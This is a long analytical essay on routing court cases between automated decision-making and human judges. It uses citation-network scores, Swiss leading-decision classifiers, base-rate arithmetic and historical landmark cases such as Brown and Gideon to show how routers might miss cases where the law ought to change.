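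*Casey* scores zero only because it is the newest of the five. In the full network it ranked above 97% of opinions by 2005, 13 years after the decision. Fowler and Jeon (2008) found in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* that an opinion's authority score takes 25 to 27 years on average to peak. When the court overrules a precedent, the new decision's score takes about ten years to overtake the old one's. A model trained on these scores during that decade would learn to rate the overruled precedent as more important than the decision that overruled it.

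The scores match expert judgments well and can identify important cases before experts do. Fowler and Jeon's method, using only opinions from before 1979, ranked the free speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) among the ten leading authorities. A standard guide to the court left *Speiser* off its list of important cases in 1979 but included it in 1997. However, the ranking still relied on 21 years of citations.

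Fowler and colleagues checked their scores by predicting which opinions courts would cite the following year. With both measures in the same model, an increase of one standard deviation in the authority score raised the chance of a Supreme Court citation by 51%, compared with 32% for the plain count. This is good evidence that the score finds the cases judges use, but weaker evidence about which cases changed the law.

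### Lists of overrulings

An overruling is the clearest kind of doctrinal change, and it can go on a list of overrulings immediately. But there are few examples to learn from. Fowler and Jeon cite counts totaling 252 overruled precedents, in a collection of 30,288 Supreme Court opinions.

Such a list also leaves out most changes in the law. If an appeal court decided when the 30 days start for a flat with a phone lock, it would make a new rule without overruling anything. Courts can also abandon a doctrine gradually. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* examines three doctrines that lost favour at the Supreme Court, including the *Lemon* test for whether a government has unlawfully established a religion. A database of express overrulings would record such a decline late or not at all.

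The research task "overruling prediction" doesn't help a router because it means recognising sentences that already overrule an earlier decision (*Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence*, 2023). Predicting overrulings in advance is difficult, according to the Congressional Research Service, partly because the Supreme Court has never given a complete list of the factors it considers or explained how it weighs them.

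Fowler and Jeon found one clue that is available before judgment. Precedents that the court overruled had an average authority score of 0.016, compared with 0.004 for other cases. A router at a supreme court could therefore give extra weight to cases that challenge a prominent precedent. This would not help the deposit court much, because nearly every claim there depends on the keys precedent, and the 1950s precedent about married couples comes up too rarely to score highly.

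### Predicting leading decisions in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court publishes some of its judgments separately as leading decisions. The president of the department that heard the case chooses them, usually because the judgment interprets the law in a new way, as Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023) explain in *One Law, Many Languages*. They imagine models using this label to pick out easier cases for "preliminary automated processing", which is close to what a router does.

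Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of the idea in *From Citations to Criticality*. They collected 138,531 cases in German, French and Italian. They trained models on cases from 2002 to 2015, used 2016 and 2017 for validation, and tested on 2018 to 2022. They gave the models only the facts section of the judgment in one version of the task, and the court's legal reasoning in the other.

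The table gives macro-F1 scores, so leading decisions count as much as all the others together. The best model in both versions had extra training on Swiss legal texts and was a Longformer, a type of model that can process long documents.

| Method | Facts only | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not leading" | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Best trained model | 58.1 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5, without task training | 46.6 | 44.8 |
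| Llama 2, without task training | 45.2 | 26.6 |

A model that always answers "not leading" scores about 98 on the ordinary decisions and 0 on the leading ones, for an average of 49. By the same arithmetic, the best facts-only model scored roughly 20 on the leading decisions. A model would get that score if it found one in five of the leading decisions and one in five of its flags was correct. With the court's reasoning, the equivalent figure is about 44%.

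This gap matters because a router has to work before anyone writes the reasoning. A judgment on the phone-lock claim might state that no court has decided the question before, and a model could easily learn to recognise such a statement, but the tenant's claim form doesn't contain one.

Even the facts-only score may overstate how well a router would do. Like the European court's statements of fact, the Swiss facts section may contain hints, because a clerk writes it after researching the relevant law, according to *One Law, Many Languages*. But appeal courts summarise the facts heavily, omitting details and legal arguments that the original filings contain. A router that read the filings might do better or worse than 58.1.

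The two general language models did worse than always answering "not leading", but that result is now of little use. Stern and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on at most 1,000 validation cases. In the prompt, they explained only that the court publishes some decisions additionally and that these count as "critical". They didn't ask whether the case raised an open legal question. Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 model on this task. Such a model could search earlier case law for a gap, which the small classifiers could not do.

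Stern and colleagues also tried to predict how influential each leading decision would become. They multiplied its number of citations by a weight that favours recent decisions:

score = citations × (year − 2002 + 1) ÷ (2023 − 2002 + 1)

A decision from 2012 with 40 citations scores 40 × 11/22 = 20, slightly more than one from 2022 with 20 citations, which scores 19.1. The decisions were then divided into four levels. The best model scored 25.8 when predicting the level from the facts and 29.1 when predicting it from the reasoning, while random guessing scored 24.1 and 25.7. So even with the court's reasoning, the models could hardly predict which leading decisions later judges would cite most.

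### Why most alarms would be false

Important cases are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The facts-only test set contained 26,239 Swiss cases, of which 950, or 3.6%, were leading decisions. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the leading decisions (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 760 leading decisions and about 2,529 other cases, so about 77% of its flags would be false alarms.

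| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leading decisions | 760 | 190 |
| Other decisions | 2,529 | 22,760 |

The detector flags 3,289 cases, and 23% of them are leading decisions. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are leading decisions. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to 97%.

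A judge who read the flagged files would find leading decisions more than six times as often as in files picked at random, so the detector would be useful for deciding what to read first. But if it were used to choose which cases go to judges, it would leave 190 leading decisions to the machine. Its macro-F1 would be about 65, higher than any Stern and colleagues achieved from the facts alone.

The deposit court's base rate is far lower than a supreme court's, because a supreme court hears cases that have already come through other courts. The same detector would flag about 10,000 of the deposit court's claims a year, twice as many as its judges can hear, to catch eight of the ten claims in which the law ought to change.

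### Judges help to make a case important

Suppose two phone-lock claims with identical facts reach different judges. One judge writes that the landlord deleted the tenant's access on 3 May, so the 30 days started then. The other sets out a general rule for when a tenant has moved out of a flat that has no keys, and explains the reasons for it. Later courts will cite the second judgment, and an official choosing leading decisions will probably pick it too. The router's training data would then contain two case files with the same facts but opposite labels.

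No model that reads only the files can learn to separate those two claims, even a much stronger one trained on perfect data, because part of what the label measures doesn't exist until the judge writes the opinion.

The American network data is consistent with this. Fowler and Jeon found that opinions with high hub scores, meaning those that cite many important precedents, were much more likely to appear on experts' lists of landmark cases. Judges choose which precedents to cite, and they probably take more care over cases they already consider important, which may explain part of the correlation.

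### Citations reward usefulness

A judgment can collect thousands of citations without changing the law. If an appeal judge summarises the settled rules on deposits in one clear paragraph, trial judges will cite it in every deposit decision. A label based on citation counts would then rank the summary above the judgment that created the keys rule.

Separating citations by kind helps only partly. Fowler and colleagues count all citations alike, including those that criticise or distinguish a case, because they want to measure whether the case is still relevant. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* also describes this as suitable for measuring relevance in a broad sense, but its own measure counts only later decisions that follow a precedent. Both methods still count cases that are merely useful summaries of the law, because judges both cite and follow them.

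An important judgment can also attract few citations because it prevents the disputes in which courts would cite it. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, call a decision clear enough to do this a "superprecedent" and say it might never be cited. Suppose an appeal court rules that a lease cannot make tenants wait 60 days to get their deposits back. Landlords remove such clauses from their leases, nobody sues over them again, and the judgment gets no citations. Landes and Posner think such cases are rare, because a general rule usually leaves something to argue about and a very specific one affects few people.

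Citation scores also change with the interests of later judges. In 1955, 19 of the 20 opinions with the highest authority scores dealt mainly with Congress's power over commerce, according to Fowler and colleagues. By 2005, most of the top cases concerned the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion. Two models trained on the same cases, one with scores from 1955 and the other with scores from 2005, would learn to rate different kinds of cases as important.

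Citation-based measures can give lower scores to cases from a period of unusually rapid doctrinal change. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren, from 1953 to 1969, overruled more precedents than any earlier court, yet Fowler and Jeon found that citations to its decisions dropped sharply. They suggest that the decisions may have given later courts too little guidance, or that more conservative judges may have preferred to cite other cases.

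### Cases that a machine has already decided

Once a two-track court opens, the router's choices affect its future training data. Suppose that in one year the law ought to change in ten claims, and the router sends four of them to judges, who write important judgments in all four. In the other six, the machine applies the existing rule, and nobody appeals, publishes the result or cites it.

At the end of the year, the court's records list four important cases, and the router escalated all of them. Its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but is actually 40%. If the court retrains the router on these records, the six missed claims count as routine cases, and similar claims get lower scores the following year.

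This would most affect claims like the wife's under the 1950s precedent. If about 20 similar claims arrive each year and the machine decides them all, the training data will contain about 400 after 20 years, all labelled "unimportant". The data would then provide strong statistical evidence that such claims never change the law, but only because no judge had heard one.

The court could instead treat the cases sent to the machine as unlabelled. This would stop the router from learning that they are routine, but the router would still have no examples of the important cases it missed. Having human judges decide a random sample of the machine's cases could provide some examples, but as slowly as it would reveal resistance to the 1950s precedent.

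## Landmark cases that looked routine

Once machines decide most cases, it is hard to tell which of those cases a judge would have used to change the law. Twentieth-century American court records avoid this problem because human judges decided every case, including some that became famous. The surviving files show what information a router would have had.

### A place at the nearest school

In 1951, 13 parents in Topeka, Kansas, sued the city's school board on behalf of their 20 children. Their amended complaint of 22 March appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). White children went to the elementary school in their own part of the city. The parents complained that their children had to travel up to two miles to separate, inferior schools because they were Black. They asked the court to strike down the Kansas statute that let cities run separate schools.

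The facts were familiar. According to the National Park Service's *The Segregation of Topeka's Public School System, 1879-1951*, the Topeka school board had long ago turned newly arrived Black children away from white schools. It had also embraced the doctrine of *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed separate facilities if they were equal.

The complaint did not mention *Plessy* or state outright the claim people now remember the case for, that separate schools are unequal even if their buildings and teachers are just as good. The board's lawyers objected that the parents had not explained how the schools were inferior, and the court told the parents to be more specific. On 29 May they added a list of differences and a sentence calling segregation "in and of itself" an inferiority, so a router that scored the case in March would not have had that sentence.

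In August 1951, three judges in Kansas ruled for the school board in *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (Huxman, 1951). Walter Huxman, who wrote the opinion, found the buildings, courses and teachers comparable in the Black and white schools, and called the remaining question "not free from difficulty". A year earlier, the Supreme Court had required the University of Texas to admit a Black student to its law school, and had stopped the University of Oklahoma from making a Black graduate student sit in a room next to the classroom. Huxman found it hard to see why separate elementary schools were different. The judges also found that segregation harms Black children (Huxman, *Civ. No. T-316*, 1951). But the Supreme Court had limited both university rulings to graduate and professional education and had not overruled *Plessy*, so the Kansas judges held that they were bound by *Plessy*.

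The Supreme Court reversed their decision in 1954, and Chief Justice Earl Warren quoted the Kansas finding of harm in his opinion.

The case had reached three judges because federal law then required a three-judge court when someone asked to block a state statute as unconstitutional. The law also let the losing side appeal directly to the Supreme Court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka*. The three-judge rule depended on what the plaintiffs asked for, not on whether the case was novel, so it applied even though a precedent answered their question. It would not help the wife whose landlord repaid her deposit to her husband, because she is challenging a precedent and not a statute.

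### A prisoner, a search and a footpath

Clarence Gideon's case matched a precedent even more closely. Florida charged him in 1961 with breaking into a pool hall and stealing money and alcohol. He could not afford a lawyer, and the trial judge refused to appoint one (National Archives, *Featured Document*). Under *Betts v. Brady* (1942), a state could refuse to appoint a lawyer for a poor defendant facing a serious non-capital charge unless there were special circumstances, such as a mental deficiency or an unusually complicated case. Florida's Supreme Court rejected Gideon's claim to a lawyer without an opinion.

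In January 1962 Gideon sent the US Supreme Court a handwritten petition from prison. "The question is very simple," he wrote (quoted in the ABA Journal's *March 18, 1963*). The justices agreed in June to hear him, and their order, *Gideon v. Cochran* (1962), asked both sides to discuss whether the court should reconsider *Betts*. The court overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), describing the facts of the two cases as "strikingly like" each other.

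*Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) changed the law on a point the defendant had barely argued. In 1957, Cleveland police looking for a bombing suspect forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house without a warrant and found books and pictures they considered obscene. Ohio convicted her of possessing them. *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949) allowed state courts to use illegally seized evidence, and Ohio's Supreme Court applied that rule to her case, according to Cleveland State University's *Mapp v. Ohio*.

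*The Start of a Revolution* (Tibbs, 2020) shows that both sides in *Mapp v. Ohio* treated the validity of the obscenity law as the main issue. Mapp complained about the police in her petition, but her brief did not mention *Wolf v. Colorado*. When a justice asked her lawyer whether he wanted the court to overrule *Wolf*, he replied, "No, I don't believe we are." The American Civil Liberties Union did ask the court to re-examine *Wolf*, but only in one paragraph of a 21-page brief.

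Accounts differ on what the justices discussed in private. According to The Florida Bar's *Forgotten Legal History*, *Wolf* did not come up at their conference. Cleveland State University reports that Justice Douglas suggested overturning it and two colleagues agreed, but they dropped the idea because they lacked a majority. The draft opinion overruling *Wolf* shocked Justice Stewart. Justice Harlan complained in dissent that five colleagues had "reached out" to overrule it.

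*Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938) began when an open door on a passing train severed Harry Tompkins's arm as he walked home beside a railway in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's courts treated people who walked along the tracks as trespassers, to whom the railway owed almost no duty of care. Tompkins therefore sued in a federal court in New York. Under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), that court could apply general common law instead of Pennsylvania's precedents, and a jury awarded him $30,000.

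According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (2020), the railway's lawyer asked the Supreme Court only to narrow *Swift*, because the doctrine usually helped corporations. The court overruled *Swift* anyway, and Tompkins lost his $30,000.

### Two paragraphs in *Chevron*

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) became a landmark because it created a rule. The US Clean Air Act imposed strict conditions on new "stationary sources" of pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a polluting machine without meeting those conditions if it cut pollution elsewhere in the plant. Environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington set the regulation aside.

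The Supreme Court almost declined to hear *Chevron*. Accepting a case takes four votes, and only two justices voted to hear this one at first, according to Biskupic's *What Sandra Day O'Connor's papers reveal about a landmark Supreme Court decision*. John McGinnis, who worked on the government's brief as an intern, recalls in Law & Liberty's *The Rise and Fall of Chevron* that he did not suspect the case would matter beyond the Clean Air Act, and he believes nobody else in the office did.

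Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinion. McKinney, in *From Justice Stevens' Papers*, found that the early drafts in the archive contained no general test for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. Stevens added one on 7 June 1984, in his sixth draft, a few hours after finishing the fifth. The test has two steps:

1. The court asks whether Congress has directly addressed the question. If it has, the court follows Congress's answer.
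2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court accepts the agency's answer as long as it is a permissible reading.

*The Story of Chevron* (Merrill, 2014) calls the case an accidental landmark and says the justices who joined the opinion paid little attention to this test. They thought they were deciding whether the agency could treat a plant as one source. *Re-Reading Chevron* (Merrill, 2021) argues that the appeals court in Washington turned two paragraphs of a 27-page opinion into a general doctrine, starting about three months after the decision. More than 18,000 federal court opinions had cited *Chevron* by the time the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, according to the Cato Institute.

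A router could not have detected the Chevron doctrine from the case file, because Justice Stevens had not yet written the opinion that created it. A test for gaps in the law would probably still have sent the case to a judge, since the Clean Air Act did not make clear whether a "stationary source" was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant.

### *Brown* in front of six routers

Suppose the federal court in Kansas had been a two-track court in March 1951, without the rule that required three judges, and its router had only the law and case files of that date. The table gives the probable result for each kind of router, based on reasoning rather than an experiment. A current language model could not provide a fair test because its training data contains many accounts of how *Brown* ended.

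| Router | Who probably decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gap test | Machine | Supreme Court precedents allow separate schools |
| Outcome confidence | Machine | The school board is very likely to win |
| Stated confidence | Machine | A language model would find the precedents clear |
| Learning to defer | Machine | Judges would follow the same precedents |
| OOD score | Depends | The result changes with the files used for comparison |
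| Significance classifier | Uncertain | The parents attack a statute, but earlier attacks on *Plessy* had failed |

The gap test could give the opposite result, depending on how someone had coded the two university cases. In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), the Supreme Court had let Mississippi send a child of Chinese descent to a school for Black children. If the university cases count only as rulings on graduate education, the Topeka board wins under *Gong Lum*. If they count as rulings that separation can itself make an education unequal, they conflict with *Gong Lum*, so the case goes to a judge. Huxman considered both readings and chose the narrow one because the Supreme Court had expressly limited its rulings, and a careful coder would probably have done the same.

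A model that predicted outcomes would have been right about the Kansas court, which ruled for the board. The complaint about inferior schools might have lowered the model's confidence a little, since *Plessy* required separate facilities to be equal. But that uncertainty would have been about the quality of Topeka's schools, and evidence that they were comparable could have reduced it.

A language model trained only on texts from before March 1951 would probably also have stated high confidence that the board should win. If the court had asked it separately whether the law was settled, it might have mentioned the university cases, as Huxman did. Its answer to a question about what justice required would have depended on its training data, which would have included both defences of segregation and attacks on it.

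Under learning to defer, the Kansas judges would have had no advantage over the machine, because both would have followed *Plessy*. Measured against the 1954 ruling, both would have been equally wrong. If the system applies any penalty for using a judge's time, the case therefore stays with the machine. Yet the Kansas hearing was valuable because it produced the finding of harm that Warren later quoted. A router that measures only the accuracy of decisions does not account for the value of such a finding.

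An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might have flagged *Brown v. Board of Education* if it compared the case with everything else in the Kansas court's files, where suits against school boards were probably rare. Compared with earlier segregation suits, the case would have looked ordinary. A flag from the first comparison would have been mostly luck, because the detector would also flag a legally routine dispute with unusual facts, such as one about brewing beer in a lighthouse.

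The significance classifier may have had the best chance of flagging the case. The parents sued on behalf of all Black families in the same position in Kansas cities with separate schools, and they wanted the court to strike down a statute. Both facts suggest an important case. But litigants had asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Plessy* on "numerous occasions", as Huxman noted, and it had always declined. A classifier trained on those attempts might have learned that attacks on *Plessy* rarely change the law. Classifiers given only the facts of a case have also done poorly at predicting the importance of Swiss cases.

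### Why strong precedents escape review

A router that measures how clearly existing law answers a question does not measure whether that answer is good, so it can give a case a high confidence score even when the rule that applies is unsound.

A router that escalates cases when its confidence is low sends judges the fewest cases under the strongest precedents. Suppose two rules are equally unjust, but judges follow the first in 99% of cases and the second in 80%. If the router escalates any case in which its confidence is below 95%, judges hear every case under the second rule, so they can criticise it, narrow it and perhaps give an appeal court a reason to overrule it. The machine decides every case under the first rule, so judges have no chance to do the same and the rate stays at 99%.

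Letting the machine apply a rule that judges follow without hesitation is usually reasonable, because most such rules are probably good enough. But the router would give an excellent rule and the rule in *Plessy* the same score if judges followed both equally often.

A close match to a precedent can make a case more suitable for overruling that precedent, while making a gap test or an OOD detector less likely to send the case to a judge. When a case differs from a precedent, judges can rely on the difference and avoid reconsidering the precedent. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court found that the separate law school was not equal to the university's, so it did not have to reconsider *Plessy*. In *Brown*, the Kansas judges had found the two sets of schools comparable, which made it much harder to avoid *Plessy* in the same way. The justices likewise had little basis for distinguishing Gideon's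 case from *Betts*.

A precedent can also look strong in the lower courts after the highest court has lost faith in it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and said it had not deferred to an agency under that doctrine since 2016. Lower courts were still bound by even "crumbling precedents", and although some found ways to avoid the doctrine, many kept applying it. A router trained on their decisions could have treated *Chevron* as settled law until the Supreme Court overruled it.

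### Cases chosen in hindsight

These examples are limited because they come from a list of famous cases. People study Gideon's petition because he won, and pay far less attention to similar petitions that failed. The examples were also chosen because their facts looked ordinary. They show that a routine-looking file can lead to a change in the law, but not how often this happens.

Routers would also have done better on the other cases than on *Brown*. A gap test would probably have escalated *Mapp*, because the validity of Ohio's obscenity law was in serious doubt, and *Chevron*, because the statute was unclear. In both cases, the judges' most important ruling was on a different point. *Erie* is harder to predict, since the railway had a plausible argument for an exception to *Swift*. Besides *Brown*, *Gideon* is the case routers would most clearly have missed.

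Some landmarks also had visibly new or strange facts. In *Rochin v. California* (1952), police had a suspect's stomach pumped for evidence. *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) was about whether an inventor could patent a living bacterium engineered to break down oil. An OOD detector would have had a good chance of flagging either case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained months of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The technology was fairly new, but precedents from the 1970s on bank and telephone records seemed to allow police to do this. A detector might have flagged the case even if a gap test had classified the law as settled.

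A case with ordinary facts can also raise an open legal question. The Federal Judicial Center describes *Swift* as a "very ordinary commercial dispute" over an unpaid bill. But New York's courts had answered the legal question inconsistently, and the federal judges who first heard the case could not agree, so a gap test would have sent it to a judge.

A fair test must also consider how well people do. Before the Supreme Court ruled in the five main examples, someone had usually seen that the law might change, but the people with the most at stake had not always seen it.

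| Case | Who raised the possibility | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown* | The parents' lawyers and Judge Huxman | Before the trial in Kansas |
| *Gideon* | The Supreme Court justices | Five months after the petition |
| *Mapp* | The ACLU | In its brief to the Supreme Court |
| *Erie* | Dissenting justices in earlier cases | Before the accident |
| *Chevron* | Apparently nobody | After the decision, in the lower courts |

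Many of the signs that these cases were important were outside the case file. The justices took Gideon's case because the right to a lawyer kept causing disputes in state and federal courts. Tibbs notes that many people expected a major ruling in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) because a decision two years earlier had confused the law on police interrogation. For *Erie*, the best clues were old dissents. Justice Field attacked the *Swift* doctrine in 1893, and Justice Holmes did so three times between 1910 and 1928. Louis Brandeis joined the last of Holmes's dissents and later wrote the opinion in *Erie*. By then, three justices from the 1928 majority had left the court. A clerk who knew this could have marked Tompkins's case as important even though his injury was ordinary.

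Other judges gave no such warning. Florida's Supreme Court did not explain why it rejected Gideon's claim, and Ohio's applied *Wolf* to Mapp's case.

These histories don't show how often human judges and clerks recognize important cases when they arrive. Measuring that would require a record of every case they marked as important, including those that turned out not to be, and of every landmark they missed. Even after a judgment, recognition can be fast or slow. *Erie* was decided in 1938, and a law review note, *Constitutional Law* (Stone, 1938), reported that same year that it had rejected *Swift*. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that it had not at first treated *Chevron* as a landmark.

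A router that looked for warning signs such as critical dissents and repeated challenges might have sent Tompkins's claim to a human judge, and perhaps *Brown* as well. But a mostly automated court would produce few of those signs.

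## Novelty built by advocates

There were warning signs that *Brown* was novel, largely because lawyers had spent two decades creating them. Its facts were ordinary, but the argument, the evidence, and the choice of plaintiffs and places were new. A router that reads only the facts of a case would miss all of these.

### The campaign against *Plessy*

By 1931, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, had a plan for challenging school segregation. Nathan Margold, its first staff attorney, thought it was unwise to attack segregation in every situation, according to AFT's *NAACP v. Jim Crow*. The lawyers began with cases they could win under *Plessy*'s requirement of equal facilities. They chose law schools because a state university system usually had only one, so it was easy to show that Black students had nothing equivalent. Milestone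 Documents' *Brown v. Board of Education* adds that the NAACP expected these cases to provoke less political hostility.

| Case | What the state offered a Black student | What the Supreme Court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaines* (1938) | Tuition at a law school in another state | A legal education inside the state |
| *Sipuel* (1948) | No law school | A legal education, without a ruling on *Plessy* |
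| *Sweatt* (1950) | A separate three-room law school | Admission to the main law school |
| *McLaurin* (1950) | Admission, but a seat apart from white students | The same treatment as other students |

In *Sipuel*, the NAACP's lead lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, had already argued that "separate but equal" had no legal foundation. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the justices ruled for Ada Sipuel but avoided that argument. Oklahoma then hastily set up a law school in a few spare rooms of its capitol.

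Each victory still made *Plessy* harder for states to satisfy. The National Park Service notes that *Sweatt* counted prestige and opportunities as part of an education, and a state can't create those by opening a makeshift separate school. After *McLaurin*, a Black student could be receiving an unequal education even at the same university as white students. Judge Huxman wrote in 1951 that the question in *Brown* was "not free from difficulty", and that difficulty came from cases the NAACP had brought.

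In 1950 Marshall called together the NAACP's board, its local presidents and dozens of lawyers, who voted to attack segregation itself. They wanted several cases at once, from several regions and not only the South, each with several plaintiffs, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Celebrating the 70th Anniversary of Brown v. Board of Education*. The Topeka chapter agreed to bring one that autumn. The Kansas Supreme Court had heard 11 school segregation cases between 1881 and 1949, according to The 74's *Brown v. the Board of Education*. Plaintiffs won some of the early ones because their towns had fewer than 15,000 people and the statute allowed segregated elementary schools only in larger cities. A model trained on those cases might have learned to check the population and predicted a win for Topeka's school board.

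The lawyers also needed evidence that segregation did harm even when the buildings were equally good. In the South Carolina case, the psychologist Kenneth Clark testified that when he showed Black children a brown doll and a white one, most preferred the white one. The experiment could not separate the effect of segregated schools from that of everything else in a segregated county, but such testimony gave judges something to rule on besides buildings and buses. Other experts testified in Kansas, where the judges made the finding of harm that Warren later quoted.

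Even then, the campaign's advisers disagreed about what to argue. At a conference in April 1952, eight months after the Kansas ruling, the law professor James Nabrit urged an all-out attack on *Plessy*, while another adviser, John Frank, warned that "the most daring army guards its lines of retreat" (WETA, *James Nabrit Jr. and His Uncompromising Assault on Segregation*, 2021). By the time the Supreme Court ruled, *Brown* combined five cases from four states and the District of Columbia, with about 150 plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *The Supreme Court rejects the separate but equal doctrine*.

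Gun-rights lawyers later built a case in a similar way. Robert Levy, who financed a challenge to Washington's handgun ban, helped recruit six plaintiffs of different ages, sexes and races. An appeals court held that only one of them, Dick Heller, could sue, because the city had refused his application to register a handgun. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held for the first time that the US Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a gun for self-defence. On paper, Heller's case was a routine permit refusal under a clear local law.

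### Whether *Brown* really looked routine

A lawyer could object that *Brown* did not look routine to anyone who read the pleadings and knew who brought the case. The parents asked the court to strike down a statute. The NAACP, which was already attacking segregation in South Carolina, supported them. They later called psychologists as witnesses, which would make little sense if the only question was whether two school buildings were equally good.

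The objection is largely right about *Brown*. A router that read the whole complaint, recognised the organisation behind it and checked for similar suits elsewhere could have sent the case to a judge in March 1951. It would only have needed to detect that serious people were asking a court to say segregation was wrong, which is much easier than judging whether it was wrong or whether the law ought to change.

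Some signs of novelty, however, appear too late for a trial court's router to use. Outsiders who advise a court through amicus briefs mostly do so on appeal. In *Mapp*, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union asked for *Wolf* to be reconsidered only when the case was at the Supreme Court.

The South Carolina case, *Briggs v. Elliott*, fits the objection less well. It grew out of parents' request for a school bus. According to American Experience's *Mr. Civil Rights*, the case still did not attack segregation directly when Marshall arrived to argue it in November 1950, and the judge, Waties Waring, challenged him to refile it so that it did. If a machine had handled the first version, it might have ordered the county to provide equal facilities and closed the case. So the pleadings in *Briggs* became unusual partly because the case had already reached a human judge.

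Relying on the litigants' identity would also favour people with an organisation behind them. Suppose two women bring the same claim under the 1950s precedent, and a women's rights group supports one of them. A router that checks for well-known advocates would send only the supported claim to a judge. The group's involvement is useful evidence of novelty, but a claim should be able to reach a judge without it.

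### Letting a party ask for a judge

A court could instead let either side request a judge by stating that it wants the law changed. American federal courts already require litigants to consider whether their claims depend on such a change. Under Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in American Inns of Court's *Frivolous Lawsuits* (2013), anyone who signs a court filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal claims rest either on existing law or on a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing it or creating new law. An older version of the rule used the phrase "good faith argument", which still appears in some rules of conduct for lawyers, such as New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 3.1. Meritorious Claims and Contentions*.

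Rule 11 limits what people may file and has nothing to do with routing, but the deposit court could borrow its distinction by asking on the claim form whether a party relies on existing law or wants it changed. A party who wants a change would name the rule, give a reason and go to a judge, while the rest would stay on the automated track.

The court would have to set a low bar for that reason. In *Hunter v. Earthgrains* (2002), a trial court sanctioned a lawyer for making an argument that binding precedent in its region rejected, and the appeals court reversed the sanction. Most other regional appeals courts had accepted the argument, and the Supreme Court later largely adopted it, as Lexplug's *Hunter v. Earthgrains Co. Bakery* explains. The first person to attack a precedent has no such support, so software that screened requests by their chance of success would tend to reject the earliest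 challenges.

Even a few requests would help. If two of the 20 people a year with claims like the wife's asked for a judge, judges would see four times as many of these claims as the monthly random sample would send them. If one judge in ten were inclined to resist the precedent, a judge would first resist it after about five years instead of 20. Reading an argument against the precedent may also make a judge more inclined to resist it.

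The trial judge would still have to follow a binding precedent, but losing can help a party reach a court that can overrule it. Waring and Marshall both expected to lose *Briggs*, and Waring reasoned that a loss on the direct challenge would go straight to the Supreme Court. A two-track court could likewise let a party who challenges a precedent present evidence to a trial judge and then appeal directly to a court that can overrule the precedent.

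### The free-text field on German tax returns

German taxpayers can already opt out of fully automated assessment. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, in the English translation published by juris, tax offices may assess a return fully automatically only if there is no reason for an official to handle it personally. Section 150(7) requires any return that could be assessed this way to include a field where taxpayers can enter information that "in their view" gives such a reason. Filling in the field is enough to bring in an official, and the reason doesn't have to pass a software check first.

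The field has appeared on income tax and VAT returns since tax year 2017, according to PwC Deutschland's *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld* (2025). The finance ministry announced a new version in December 2025, which Grant Thornton's *New codes in tax return forms* describes. Taxpayers now enter a number in a field called 500:

1. They could not declare some relevant facts.
2. They deliberately depart from the tax authorities' view because they interpret the law differently.
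3. They want staff to examine the facts in depth.
4. More than one of these applies.

The second option is very close to what the deposit court would need, because it separates legal disagreements from complicated facts. But it is still a way to dispute the authorities' reading of the law, and the official who handles the return cannot overrule a statute or a court.

Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that advises on such returns, warns that using the field can lead to a manual review that delays a refund. It also sees legal risks either way, because leaving the field blank could look like concealment, while filling it in invites scrutiny that could lead to criminal proceedings. A tenant who questioned a precedent wouldn't risk prosecution, but might well give up on the challenge if it meant waiting six months for £800.

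The default also matters. For one version of the income tax form, the finance ministry (BMF) instructed taxpayers to enter a "1" on a particular line if their figures differed from the data the authorities held electronically. Otherwise, those data would overwrite the taxpayer's figures. A taxpayer who disagreed but missed the line could therefore lose the point without anyone considering it.

German law can also help people who never ask. Section 165 of LawEuro's *The Fiscal Code of Germany* lets a tax office make an assessment provisional while a top court considers whether the tax law is valid or how to interpret it. The office can amend the assessment after the ruling, so one taxpayer's test case can protect thousands of others. If one wife's challenge reached the appeal court, the deposit court could likewise mark its other judgments under the 1950s precedent as provisional. But landlords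 who had won would have to wait to find out whether they still owed money.

### People without lawyers

The wife can request a judge only if she knows that a rule blocks her claim. Without a lawyer, she would probably write that the deposit came out of her wages and that she wants it back. Gideon made a similar mistake when he told his trial judge that the Supreme Court said he was entitled to a lawyer, although *Betts* had held otherwise. If a form had asked whether he relied on existing law or wanted it changed, he would probably have ticked "existing law", and the machine would have rejected his claim.

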